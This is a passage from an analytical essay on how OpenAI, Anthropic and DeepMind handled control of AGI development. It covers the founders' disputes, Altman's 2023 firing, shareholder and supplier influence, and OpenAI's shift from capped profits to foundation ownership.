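By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company and had begun to fear each other. Musk wanted initial control, though he expected his influence to fall to about a quarter as the board grew. Sutskever and Brockman replied that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that they shared his fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis, so it made no sense to create a company that would allow one under Musk. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether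 AGI was really his main motivation. They admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they were thinking about what their own shares would be worth.

Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* says the talks ended because the others refused him full control. In his email, though, Musk complained that he might be paying for a startup whose founders wouldn't commit to staying.

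Sutskever and Brockman's letter is the most insightful document in the collection because in it they apply the founders' fear to the founders themselves. If whoever builds AGI first could rule the world, then good character is poor protection, and a structure that nobody could use to take that power would be better. Altman made a similar point in 2026, writing that AGI has a "ring of power" quality and that the answer is "for no one to have the ring" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). That is a much better reason to spread the technology widely than to want one's own company to build it first.

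Anthropic has put more weight on the risk of careless developers. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios, based on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. If it is easy, Anthropic's existence matters much less, since even a fairly careless company would avoid a catastrophe. If it is practically impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and warn others. A careful developer makes the most difference in the middle scenario, where safety is difficult but achievable.

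The argument for founding a careful lab therefore depends heavily on the middle scenario, and nobody knows whether we are in it. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Anthropic's policy in 2023 was to assume that it might be in the worst scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Training ever larger models fits that policy only if researchers need the larger models to get that evidence.

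### What a careful lab could influence

Anthropic's *Core views* says a major reason the company exists is its belief that safety research must be done on frontier models, which requires an institution that can both work with large models and put safety first. It doesn't name OpenAI there, but the founders had left OpenAI over doubts about its commitment to safety, and evidently thought it didn't meet the second requirement. They already knew how to work with large models, having led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's breakthrough language model.

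Anthropic gave several reasons why safety research needed large models. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having two AIs debate so that a person can judge which is right, don't work on small models. Methods that do work may stop working as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will want proof, which can only come from studying large models.

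Safety research alone wouldn't help much if other companies ignored it. Andy Matuschak, commenting on *Core views*, objected that Anthropic hadn't explained why rivals would pay attention, or how its founders, funders and employees would resist strong incentives to speed up. Amodei (2026) answers the point about rivals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with what he calls the "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

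The mechanism is plausible, though Amodei is not a neutral source. It should work best when a company would rather adopt a practice than lose a good researcher, such as publishing a safety policy or funding an interpretability team (which studies what happens inside a model). It is unlikely to persuade a competitor to hold back a finished model for six months.

Law could do that, and Anthropic has lobbied for it. Karpf complains that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring every company to run tests that Anthropic already runs. But a company that sincerely believed in those tests would also run them first and then ask for a law. Anthropic's support for a rule that burdened it more than its competitors would be better evidence of sincerity.

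### How the argument leads to growth

To have influence, the founders needed to be at the frontier, which required chips that cost more than donors would give. Investors would provide the money but expected revenue, so the founders had to sell products, which had not been part of the founding argument.

The emails show OpenAI's founders taking most of these steps in about three years. Before the 2015 launch, Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In July 2017 Sutskever told him that building safe AGI would take a lot of capital, and OpenAI has published his estimate that the hardware could cost up to $10 billion. The founders considered raising money by selling a cryptocurrency token, until members of the safety team raised concerns and Musk refused to support it.

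In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that staying small wasn't safe. Google could copy whatever OpenAI published and run it on far more chips, so a lab that couldn't compete but kept publishing might be "making things worse". Karpathy wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales would pay for the research. He also warned that building a product from scratch would distract from research, and that investors might push a for-profit OpenAI in the wrong direction.

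OpenAI took investors' money, but in its March 2019 announcement of its for-profit arm, it still said that it could create the most value by developing new technology and "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to make money only after it had built safe AGI. It released ChatGPT less than four years later.

Anthropic also moved from safety research to commercial products, and did so faster. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, partly to avoid showing off what frontier models could do. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. By 2026 it was telling Claude that commercial success was "central to our mission" because it pays for research on frontier models and increases the company's influence.

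Each step is reasonable if one accepts the step before it, but nothing in the argument establishes how much influence is enough. Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading but works better for the one that is, so a company always has a reason to grow further.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", but it also contains what people call the assist clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A typical trigger would be the project having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The clause follows from the founding argument, since if the aim is for careful people to build AGI, it shouldn't matter which of them do it.

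The Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it was always going to be hard to apply, because OpenAI would decide whether the rival shared its values and how close it was to AGI, and would settle the details case by case. Anthropic looks like the obvious candidate, but OpenAI would have to concede that a competitor founded by people who had left over safety was careful enough to deserve its help. OpenAI has kept competing with it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the clause as part of a structure that gave it the right incentives. The principles that Altman published in April 2026 omit the clause and say only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, so the company hadn't formally withdrawn the promise.

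Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. That removes the pressure from customers, but the company still has to pay for chips with investors' money. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, written that autumn, doubted that either Safe Superintelligence or Anthropic could stay independent. It estimated that the next models would need something like $100 billion. To raise that much, it argued, a lab would have to join a company that already had the money or look normal to ordinary investors, for instance in a public share sale, which Anthropic has since held.

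### Seeking power for good reasons

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a more general version of this point. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, try to control which values AI systems learn, favor people who share their concerns when giving out jobs and grants, and keep research and models secret.

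Ngo granted that nobody gets anything done without some power, but he thought the safety community sought it more than most advocacy groups do. Its members judge actions mainly by their results, and power helps with almost any result. They see the problem as unusually urgent, expect the rest of the world to act too late, and concentrate on persuading elites. Outsiders can't easily check motives, so they judge by who ends up with power, and they push back. He saw public attacks on billionaire funding and on labs that keep their models closed as part of this reaction.

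Ngo advised working on legitimacy, for instance by informing the public and building safeguards against concentrated power, and caring more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already worry about AI. He later warned about people who think it's their job to "ensure" that AI goes well. He said they will want to control anyone who might spoil the plan, and when others resist, they will become more worried and seek still more control. Ngo didn't mention OpenAI's mission, which is to "ensure" that AGI benefits all of humanity.

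Some readers objected that Ngo worked for OpenAI, which was seeking far more power than any safety campaigner and would benefit if campaigners lost influence. Ngo had written that AI companies were also strongly power-seeking, but that everyone already took this into account. The objection doesn't refute his argument, but it means the argument applies more strongly to the labs than to the wider movement he chose to discuss. A later reviewer thought the post had turned out to be nearly useless, because AI safety will become a partisan issue in the United States as soon as enough voters care about it, however cooperative its advocates are.

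Ngo argues that a careful founder and an ambitious one would do many of the same things. Both would raise billions, hire the best researchers and keep their methods secret.

### Did the new labs speed up the race?

Critics of the founding argument say acting on it made the danger worse. A commenter on the released emails argues that DeepMind had no real competition until OpenAI arrived and started a race. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". But he argues that refusing to build would deprive humanity of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, and that the overall risk is lower than it would be without Anthropic.

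Whether starting a lab reduces risk depends on whether its safety work outweighs the hurry it causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the lab never exists, and that its entry makes every lab hurry, which raises the risk to 24%. If its safety work then cuts the risk across the industry by a quarter, the risk falls to 18% and the founders were right to start it. If the cut is only a tenth, the risk is nearly 22% and they should not have. Nobody has good estimates of either effect.

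The emails contain some evidence of racing. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to the whole team, and the next day OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000. But a bidding war clearly speeds up AI only if it draws new researchers into the field, rather than just moving the same people between employers.

In the spring of 2022, Anthropic had a chatbot and held it back. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's defenders can say that its restraint delayed such chatbots by a few months at most and gave a competitor the lead. But OpenAI's founders had started it because they believed the same argument for building AI before careless developers did. OpenAI had also learned to build large language models partly from the people who later founded Anthropic, so to some extent they had created the careless rival they were worried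 about.

The dispute also tends to leave out other options careful people had. Interconnects suggested, apparently in earnest, that worried researchers might do more good by joining Google, because making a widely used system somewhat safer helps more than making a perfectly safe one that nobody uses. The founders can also be compared with the safety campaigners and outside testers who never trained a large model.

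Several kinds of evidence would help settle the matter. Google's internal records from 2015 to 2023 could show whether it increased its spending or released products earlier because of OpenAI, or would have done so anyway as chips got cheaper. Musk's lawsuit revealed how OpenAI reacted to DeepMind, but we also need to know how DeepMind reacted to OpenAI. Rivals' records could show whether they adopted expensive safety practices because Anthropic had them. If they did, that would support Amodei's account much better than his recollections can. Researchers could also check how many of the most important safety discoveries of the past few years required a frontier model. If outsiders with small models could have made most of them, the strongest reason for a safety lab to train frontier models would largely disappear.

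## How dependence on money, chips and staff shifts control

To reach the frontier, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had to rely on investors, chip suppliers and researchers, many of whom had not come for the mission. Economists have worked out in some detail how shareholders can push a company away from its purpose. But when OpenAI's board tried to remove the chief executive in 2023, the company's employees and main supplier stopped it.

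### How a company with decent shareholders drifts

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) show that a buyer who cares only about money can take over a company even when its shareholders dislike doing harm.

Suppose the company has a million shares and can use either a clean process or a polluting one. Each share is worth $100 with the clean process and $150 with the polluting one. Polluting would add $50 million in profit, which is less than the $60 million of damage it would do to other people, or $60 per share. Everyone expects the board to keep using the clean process, so the shares trade at $100.

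A bidder now offers $110 a share to anyone who sells, whether or not enough other people do. The bidder also announces that, once it has more than half of the shares, it will force the remaining holders out at $105.

A retired teacher who owns 100 shares and hates pollution would be financially better off selling them whether or not the bid succeeds. If it fails, she has sold at $110 and can buy her shares back at $100, which leaves her $1,000 richer. If it succeeds, she gets $110 a share instead of $105, which leaves her $500 better off than if she had kept them.

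Her dislike of pollution hardly affects her decision. In a company with thousands of small holders, the chance that her shares decide the outcome might be one in 10,000. Her shares' portion of the damage is $6,000, so a one-in-10,000 chance of causing it counts for only 60 cents in her decision. The other holders reason the same way, so they all sell, and the bidder makes $40 a share by polluting.

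The result can be different if the shareholders vote on which process to use. The teacher's vote is as unlikely to matter as her decision in the takeover was, but she no longer collects a premium whatever the others do. Her vote affects her profit and the damage only if it tips the result, so she can ignore every other case and compare the extra $5,000 her shares would be worth under the dirty process with $6,000 of damage. She votes for the clean process if a dollar of harm to strangers bothers her more than losing about 83 cents of her own. The company stays clean if most shareholders feel the same way.

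The model's outcome depends on how much of the harm each shareholder feels responsible for. Hart and Zingales assume that she feels responsible only for a part proportional to her shareholding. If the teacher felt responsible for all $60 million, she would treat a one-in-10,000 chance of causing it as a $6,000 loss, and might well refuse to sell. Hart and Zingales chose this assumption because concern for society would otherwise far outweigh money in small shareholders' decisions.

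Takeovers also push companies only toward higher profit, because an environmentalist who bought the polluting company would have to pay at least $150 a share for shares worth $100 after the cleanup. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift".

They acknowledge that the kind of takeover in their model has largely disappeared in the United States. Legal decisions in Delaware have made it very hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and a common defense called a poison pill in effect requires a bidder to win a vote first. They think some drift continues because many directors wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximize the share price. But some shareholders press companies to do things that may lower their market value, as *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes.

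The 2017 paper also leaves open whether a clean company may do some harm itself if it would otherwise lose its market to a dirtier rival that would do more. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had already answered that question for themselves.

### Employees and suppliers who own shares

In 2023, nobody could have taken over OpenAI by buying shares, because a nonprofit controlled it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic had weakened ordinary shareholders but left themselves exposed to employees and suppliers they couldn't do without. Both companies had given these "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, large stakes in future profits.

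A young company pays in shares because it doesn't earn enough to pay scarce researchers what they could get elsewhere, and banks are reluctant to lend to it.

Owning shares changes what employees want. Suppose an engineer owns $1 million of stock, and her company can either test a new model for another year or release it now. Testing would not change the company's value. Releasing the model now is equally likely to quadruple that value or ruin the company, so on average her stock would be worth $2 million. An engineer who earned only a salary would prefer testing, because she would lose her job if the company failed and gain nothing if the release succeeded. AI researchers have less reason to fear losing their jobs, since another lab would soon hire them.

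A cloud company that only rents computers to a customer wants that customer to survive and pay its bills. If the cloud company also owns part of the customer, it profits when the customer takes a risk that succeeds. In either case, it doesn't consider the harm that a bad release does to everyone else.

Employees probably want less risk than the argument implies. Someone with nearly all her savings in one company's stock may become cautious, especially just before a chance to sell.

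The chapter is more convincing about power. Unhappy ordinary shareholders can sell their shares without disrupting the company, but the company can't train its next model if its researchers leave or its cloud provider withdraws. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. This is resource dependence again, except that the supplier also has a share of the profits to protect.

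### The firing of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. They were Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman, and the four also removed Brockman as chairman. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. It gave no examples, but it said that the independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, owned no shares in OpenAI.

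The directors had relied partly on a 52-page report that Sutskever wrote at their request. The report alleged "a consistent pattern of lying" and an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) coverage of the trial in Musk's lawsuit. Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board made interim chief executive, had similar complaints. She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

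The board hadn't warned Microsoft, which had more to lose than any other outsider. In three deals since 2019, Microsoft had invested $13 billion and obtained an exclusive license to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could sell them too. Microsoft could also place 20 employees at OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the firing surprised him and that he couldn't get clear reasons from the directors. He called it "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

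The board had expected Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) lists three more departures by that evening, including the director of research.

The directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger. Sutskever later said in a deposition that Anthropic at first showed "excitement" about the idea (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). The talks soon collapsed over what Sutskever called practical obstacles. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he remembered the other directors as much keener on the merger than he was, which Toner publicly denied. A merger might have given OpenAI leaders who cared more about safety, but it would also have put two of the leading labs under one management, even though their founders feared concentrated control.

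Over the weekend Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI division, and assured all of OpenAI's employees that it would have jobs for them too. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep the two men from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk.

About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned.

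The employees also had money at stake. They'd had few chances to sell their shares, and investors had been arranging to buy some. According to the Harvard chapter, investors started pulling out after the firing and considered valuing the shares at zero. After Altman returned, the sale closed in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

Altman returned as chief executive four days after the board dismissed him. Sutskever voted to bring him back and testified that he'd feared the turmoil would destroy the company. He called the move "a Hail Mary". Of the four directors who fired Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board. In 2026 Musk's lawyers showed the jury texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed who the new directors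 should be.

The crisis is strong evidence that employees and a supplier can overrule a board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and nobody had to sue or outvote them to reverse the decision. Microsoft was in a better position than OpenAI to survive a breakup because it already had a license to the technology. Nadella said that if OpenAI had imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear." But Microsoft also had something to lose, and its share price fell when the news broke.

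The evidence about motives is much weaker, and the Harvard chapter calls its own account speculation. Some employees may have signed to save the share sale, but others may have liked Altman, resented a firing that nobody would explain, or not wanted to be the only person on their team who refused. Researchers could normally check whether the employees with the most stock were the most likely to sign, but nine in ten signed, which leaves few non-signers for comparison.

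Money doesn't easily explain Sutskever's behavior. He told the court in 2026 that his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), yet he had helped start the revolt against Altman. He also gave the best defense of the people who ended it: "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure." If the staff had left, the nonprofit would have kept its legal powers over a company with hardly anyone in it, and the researchers would have been building AGI for Microsoft's shareholders. Someone who cared only about the mission could have signed the letter to prevent that.

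### Trust or safety

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI did not publish their report (OODA Loop, 2024) but released a summary.

According to OpenAI's summary, the old board fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers found that the directors had been within their rights but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

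If the review is right, the crisis is a poor example of amoral drift. The directors hadn't tried to delay a model or give up revenue for safety, so the employees and Microsoft didn't overrule them on such a decision. The staff's shares gave them a reason to want the old management back, but they could want that without wanting riskier products. The superstakeholder theory is correct about who had the power, but this case doesn't show that the employees and Microsoft used it to make OpenAI less safe.

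Trust and safety are hard to separate in this case, though. A board that oversees a lab for humanity's benefit learns most of what it knows from the chief executive, and it can't judge whether a model is safe if it doubts what he tells it. Sutskever complained about safety as well as lying in his report. Fortune (2025) cites reporting by the journalist Karen Hao that Murati told staff in 2023 she wasn't comfortable "about Sam leading us to AGI". Sutskever said he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button". They were worried about who would control AGI, as OpenAI's founders had been in 2015. The review's finding would still be correct if the directors shared that worry, since they could have done so without objecting to any particular product.

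Outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached their conclusion. The board that commissioned the review also existed because of Altman's return, which is a reason for some caution but doesn't show the finding is wrong.

The board might still have lost if it had fired Altman over a specific danger. Some staff had joined OpenAI because they worried about safety, and clear evidence might have kept them on the directors' side. But they would have had the same shares to lose, and Microsoft could have made the same offer.

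### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders had also failed to secure the independence they wanted. They sold the company to Google in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, and obtained a promise of an ethics board, but Google never said publicly who sat on it. They then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that one idea was a structure used by nonprofits, because the founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that year.

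DeepMind's founders were asking for something like the legal control that OpenAI's nonprofit already had. Google owned DeepMind, so it could simply refuse. Microsoft had no right to overrule OpenAI's directors, who were defeated only after nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. The nonprofit's legal control made the directors harder to defeat, but it wasn't enough to protect them.

Formal independence probably wouldn't have changed much at DeepMind. Google's parent company wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019. An independent DeepMind would still have needed someone to pay for its researchers and computers, and if that was Google, DeepMind's directors would have been in roughly the same position as OpenAI's in 2023.

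### Suppliers as owners at Anthropic

Anthropic's suppliers own a large share of the company. Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4% when its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if they all converted to shares, although a cap limits how many can convert at a time. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, bought a much smaller stake in a private sale alongside the public offering. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) uses the final prospectus to calculate what each supplier received. The table draws on both sources and values the shares at the offering price of $83.

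| Supplier | Value of its shares | What Anthropic has committed to pay it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $161 billion | at least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | about $147 billion | at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Broadcom | about $1 billion | about $125.2 billion in rent over five years |

Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are worth more than all the spending Anthropic has promised them. By the Harvard chapter's reasoning, the two companies should therefore think mainly like shareholders and favor growth, even at some risk.

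Broadcom is more like a landlord than a shareholder, since the rent is worth over a hundred times as much as its shares in Anthropic. It has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward that rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic receives no cash, because Broadcom accepts the notes in place of rent. Interest of 9% a year is normally added to the debt. Broadcom would lose both the rent and the loan if Anthropic failed, so it should be more cautious than Google, but about bankruptcy rather than harm to the public.

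None of these shares carries a vote on general matters, so suppliers can't use them to choose directors, but their contracts give them other rights. Zinner writes in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that the contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, but that this doesn't show any supplier has used its rights to apply pressure. One term directly rewards growth by letting Google make part of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic redacted the revenue targets in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

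The cloud companies have also become a major sales channel for Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that customers who bought Claude through their marketplaces accounted for roughly 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% three years earlier. Google and Amazon also sell their own AI models. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud partners may prioritize their own need for chips, or the needs of competitors they have invested in, over Anthropic's. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

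Employees have also gained some formal power. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of staff shares that carry votes on limited matters but no claim on profits. According to Rijo, an employee who goes to work for a competitor loses these shares. Losing them would do little to prevent a walkout like the one OpenAI's staff threatened, because the people leaving would give up only their votes.

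Even so, Anthropic is probably less exposed than OpenAI was in 2023. It buys computing power from several companies, so no single one could easily shut it down. It also has far more money. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, and Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion more from the share sales. Its commitments for the twelve months after September total about $70.7 billion.

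Anthropic's longer-term spending commitments are much larger, totaling about $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing. It must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage". If its board held back a profitable model for a year, Anthropic would still owe these payments, even if no supplier or employee had objected to the decision.

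## OpenAI's nonprofit control and its limit on profits

Since 2015 OpenAI has used its legal structure to limit what investors can demand of it. It has replaced that structure twice because it needed more money, each time giving investors more than they had before.

### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no owners who could demand a return or sell the lab to Google. In its own history, OpenAI (2024) reports $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The founders thought these resources could achieve a lot because they expected progress to depend mainly on good researchers' ideas and less on large computers.

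By 2019 they had changed their minds and estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than seventy times all the cash they had received. So they created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which they called a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a set multiple of what they put in, and the nonprofit owned any returns above that. OpenAI (2019) set the multiple at 100 for its first investors and expected lower ones in later rounds.

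In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If the investment earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If it earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it.

TechCrunch reported complaints that a cap of 100 times the original investment was a limit in name only, and suggested that 10 or 20 times might have been enough. The cap looks less absurd now that OpenAI's value has passed $300 billion. At $300 billion, someone who invested when the company was worth $3 billion would reach a hundredfold return, ignoring dilution by later investors.

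The cap dealt with one danger, that OpenAI would build AGI, earn an enormous share of the world's income and owe all of it to a few shareholders. It did little about ordinary commercial pressure, since an investor who has made five times her money still wants the company to grow.

The nonprofit's board also controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. This warning appeared in a large purple box. Despite these agreements, employees and Microsoft got the board's dismissal of Altman reversed in 2023.

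By then the cap may already have been weakening. OpenAI negotiated it separately with each investor, and *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a hundredfold cap would pass 600-fold within ten years. An investment still below its cap would have to grow by more than 20% a year to reach it.

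### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in that much money wanted ordinary shares. It also complained that the existing structure didn't let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, a restriction it had promoted as an advantage in 2019.

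The nonprofit would have become rich and lost its power over the company. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), press reports put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024 on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, "all of humanity", according to Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it had decided, after talks with both offices and with civic leaders, to keep the nonprofit in control. It did not concede any legal fault. Ten days later, in a letter to Bonta answering a petition from critics, OpenAI (2025) wrote that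 many of the critics' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

OpenAI removed the profit cap. Altman told employees that it "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many AGI companies. This is a weak argument for removing it. If competition keeps profits modest, investors will rarely reach the cap, so keeping it would cost them little. The cap would matter most if one company came to dominate, which nobody in 2025 could rule out. OpenAI's argument about fundraising is stronger, because an investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival has little reason to accept capped ones.

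Altman also described the founders' fears differently in his letter. He recalled that many people around OpenAI in its early days thought only a few trusted people should have AI, and wrote that the company now wanted to put it in everyone's hands. In terms of access, OpenAI has moved away from concentrated power since 2015. But ChatGPT users have no say in what OpenAI builds next, and the nonprofit's control was supposed to protect people in those decisions.

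### A capped return or a quarter of the shares

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. None of these stakes has a cap on returns.

Whether that was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how much the company ends up being worth, as a rough calculation shows. It assumes that a buyer pays cash for the whole company and the owners divide the money at once. It ignores taxes, earlier payouts, the reported annual increase in the cap, later dilution and the nonprofit's small stake below the cap. Under the old structure, investors and employees together could take a fixed total, and the nonprofit would get the rest.

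OpenAI has never disclosed the total of its caps, so the table shows the results for two assumed caps. Investors who put in $10 billion, OpenAI's estimate from 2019, could receive up to $1 trillion if returns were capped at 100 times their investment, or $200 billion if capped at 20 times.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share if others can take $1 trillion | Nonprofit's share if others can take $200 billion | Foundation's share with 26% |
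|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $300 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | $1.05 trillion | $325 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $9.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the warrant |

The company was worth about $500 billion at the restructuring, and in late 2026 it was asking new investors to accept a valuation of $1.25 trillion. With the higher total, the 26% stake pays the nonprofit more than the cap does until the company is worth about $1.35 trillion. With the lower total, the cap pays more once the company is worth $270 billion. At $10 trillion, the cap pays much more in both cases.

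The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. The warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make the company worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same, so it adds nothing in the first two rows of the table. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that OpenAI hasn't said publicly how many shares the warrant covers. If it let the Foundation buy a tenth of the company at ten times the 2025 price, then at a company value of $10 trillion the Foundation would pay $500 billion for shares worth $1 trillion, bringing its total to $3.1 trillion. To match the $9 trillion in the table, the Foundation would have to end up with 90% of the company.

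Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, puts the value taken from the nonprofit in the hundreds of billions. That estimate is reasonable for anyone who takes AGI as seriously as OpenAI does. With the $1 trillion total, a one-in-ten chance of the $10 trillion outcome is worth $900 billion to the nonprofit under the cap and $260 billion under the stake, before counting the warrant. The word "theft" is harder to defend, because the nonprofit's board unanimously approved the terms after consulting independent financial advisers, and a company that couldn't raise money under the cap might never have been worth $10 trillion.

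The Foundation can also spend money now, whereas under the cap it might have waited decades for investors to collect their returns. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the Foundation would start by committing $25 billion to health and to protecting society against AI's risks. Even Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, counts the earlier spending as a benefit.

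Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favor speed. But according to OpenAI, the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so the Foundation would earn just as much if the company grew slowly at first but reached the same price. The warrant does reward size, but so did the cap, since the nonprofit would have kept every dollar above it.

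### The Foundation's powers

The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring, subject to conditions set out in Delaware's statement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). These conditions are the main reason the Foundation is more than a large shareholder.

A special share called Class N gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint the company's directors, as well as the right to remove them. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, stresses that this share is separate from the 26% stake, so the Foundation could sell all its ordinary stock and still choose the board. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create other shares that can elect directors.

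The Foundation may give up these rights. It has to tell California's attorney general 21 days before consenting to lose its sole right to appoint directors, but most of the people who would make that decision also sit on the company's board.

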